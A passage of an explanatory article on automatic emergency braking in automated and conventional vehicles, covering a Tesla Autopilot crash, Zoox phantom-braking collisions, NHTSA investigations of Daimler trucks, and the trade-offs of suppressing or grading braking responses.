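| 3 to 0 | No vehicle to follow; accelerated from 21 to 31 mph |
| 0.49 | Detected a stationary object in its path; warned the driver by sight and sound |
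| 0 | Hit the truck; automatic emergency braking had not activated |

For most of the acceleration before the crash, the system had not detected the truck, so the car was not accelerating toward a hazard it had forecast. The system recognised the hazard only in the last half-second, and the car did not brake. Tesla told investigators that automatic braking required both the radar and the camera to identify a threat, and that unusual vehicle shapes could delay identification. Requiring both sensors to agree guards against phantom braking, but it may have kept the car from braking here. The camera's data were not available, so investigators could not confirm which sensor had failed to identify the truck.

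Judging roughly from the recorded speeds, earlier detection would have helped much more than a more sensitive braking rule. The car was about 6.6 m from the truck when it gave the warning. Braking at 8 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph, or 23 mph with a 0.2-second delay in the brakes. Three seconds before impact, the truck was about 35 m away and the car was still doing 21 mph, so braking at only 1.3 m/s² would have stopped it in time.

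The NTSB listed the probable cause as the driver's inattention and overreliance on the system, together with an Autopilot design that let him disengage from driving. Tesla's manual had warned that the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle that comes into view when the vehicle ahead moves away.

### When braking causes the crash

Two crashes involving Zoox test cars in April 2024 show the danger of unnecessary hard braking. In Zoox's account, a car in Las Vegas braked harder than it needed to for a cyclist beside it while a motorcyclist was accelerating behind it, apparently to overtake. The motorcycle hit the back of the car. Four days later, in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes quickly approached another Zoox car from behind and crossed from its left side to its right. The software wrongly forecast a collision and braked hard. The motorcycle then ran into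 the car, probably because of the braking.

NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that Zoox's cars contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. Zoox recalled the software in 258 vehicles in March 2025, although it had finished installing the corrected version in November 2024. The company maintained that neither fault was a safety defect, because the situations were rare and the crashes were not severe. Zoox reported no further cases after the San Francisco crash, and NHTSA closed its investigation.

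Conventional vehicles also brake for hazards that don't exist. On 23 October 2025, NHTSA upgraded an investigation of about 250,000 Daimler trucks whose automatic emergency braking may stop them unexpectedly. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) cites 347 reports, including 24 that involve a crash, 13 that involve an alleged injury and one that involves a death. Daimler replied that the vast majority of false activations are very brief and slow the truck by 5 mph. A similar NHTSA investigation covers about 295,000 Honda cars.

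Daimler fitted two makes of braking system to the same truck models, and one, Wabco's OnGuard, had a significantly lower rate of complaints. This suggests that a better design can avoid many false alarms, but OnGuard might also brake less often for everything, including real hazards. The published figures don't include the crashes either system prevented.

### Should software hold back the brakes?

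The case for suppression rests on crashes like Zoox's. *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*, by Beyerer, Doll and colleagues, describes a system for stopping cars after electrical failures, but its reasoning also applies here. They consider full braking typically safest at low speed on dry city streets. On a wet road or a motorway with a vehicle close behind, it can cause a skid or a rear-end crash. It can also leave the car stopped on a railway crossing.

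The argument against suppression is that it may leave nothing to stop the car. Braking in response to a good alarm can be very effective. *Dual Stress* (2026) reran 85 simulated collisions with full braking from the moment its monitor raised the alarm, and the car avoided 82 of them. The experiment didn't test braking when there was no alarm, so it doesn't show how much the alarm's timing contributed.

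Results from real crashes are less encouraging. OTI's *Analysis of AEB Fitted Passenger Cars in Fatal Road Crashes in Finland* (2026), from the Finnish Crash Data Institute, reports that automatic braking began in only two of 75 fatal crashes. In eight, the driver's actions prevented it from activating, and in many others the system could not detect the type of hazard, such as crossing or oncoming traffic. These figures are weak evidence of how well automatic braking works in general, because the sample excludes crashes that it prevented or made survivable. They do show that a braking layer can't protect against hazards it wasn't designed to detect.

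Suppression is easier to justify when an attentive driver can brake instead. There was no attentive driver in Tempe, and there is never one in a driverless car. A fixed delay is also the same whether the road behind is empty or a motorcycle is 5 m away. Checking behind the car before choosing how hard to brake would address the risk of a rear-end crash more directly.

The system can also brake harder as the evidence of a hazard gets stronger. In the example from the Cruise crash, easing off was worthwhile but braking to a stop was not. Slowing slightly on weak evidence gives the car more time to confirm the hazard and makes a later stop less violent. In Zoox's San Francisco crash, a gentler response would also have given the motorcyclist behind more room.

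Choosing the thresholds well requires knowing the false alarm rate and the detection rate of the same system, and manufacturers seldom publish either. In *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (April 2026), NHTSA asked Daimler for its requirements on both, including the curve that relates correct detections to false alarms. The agency also asked for the thresholds at which the trucks brake and the actions a driver can take to override the braking.
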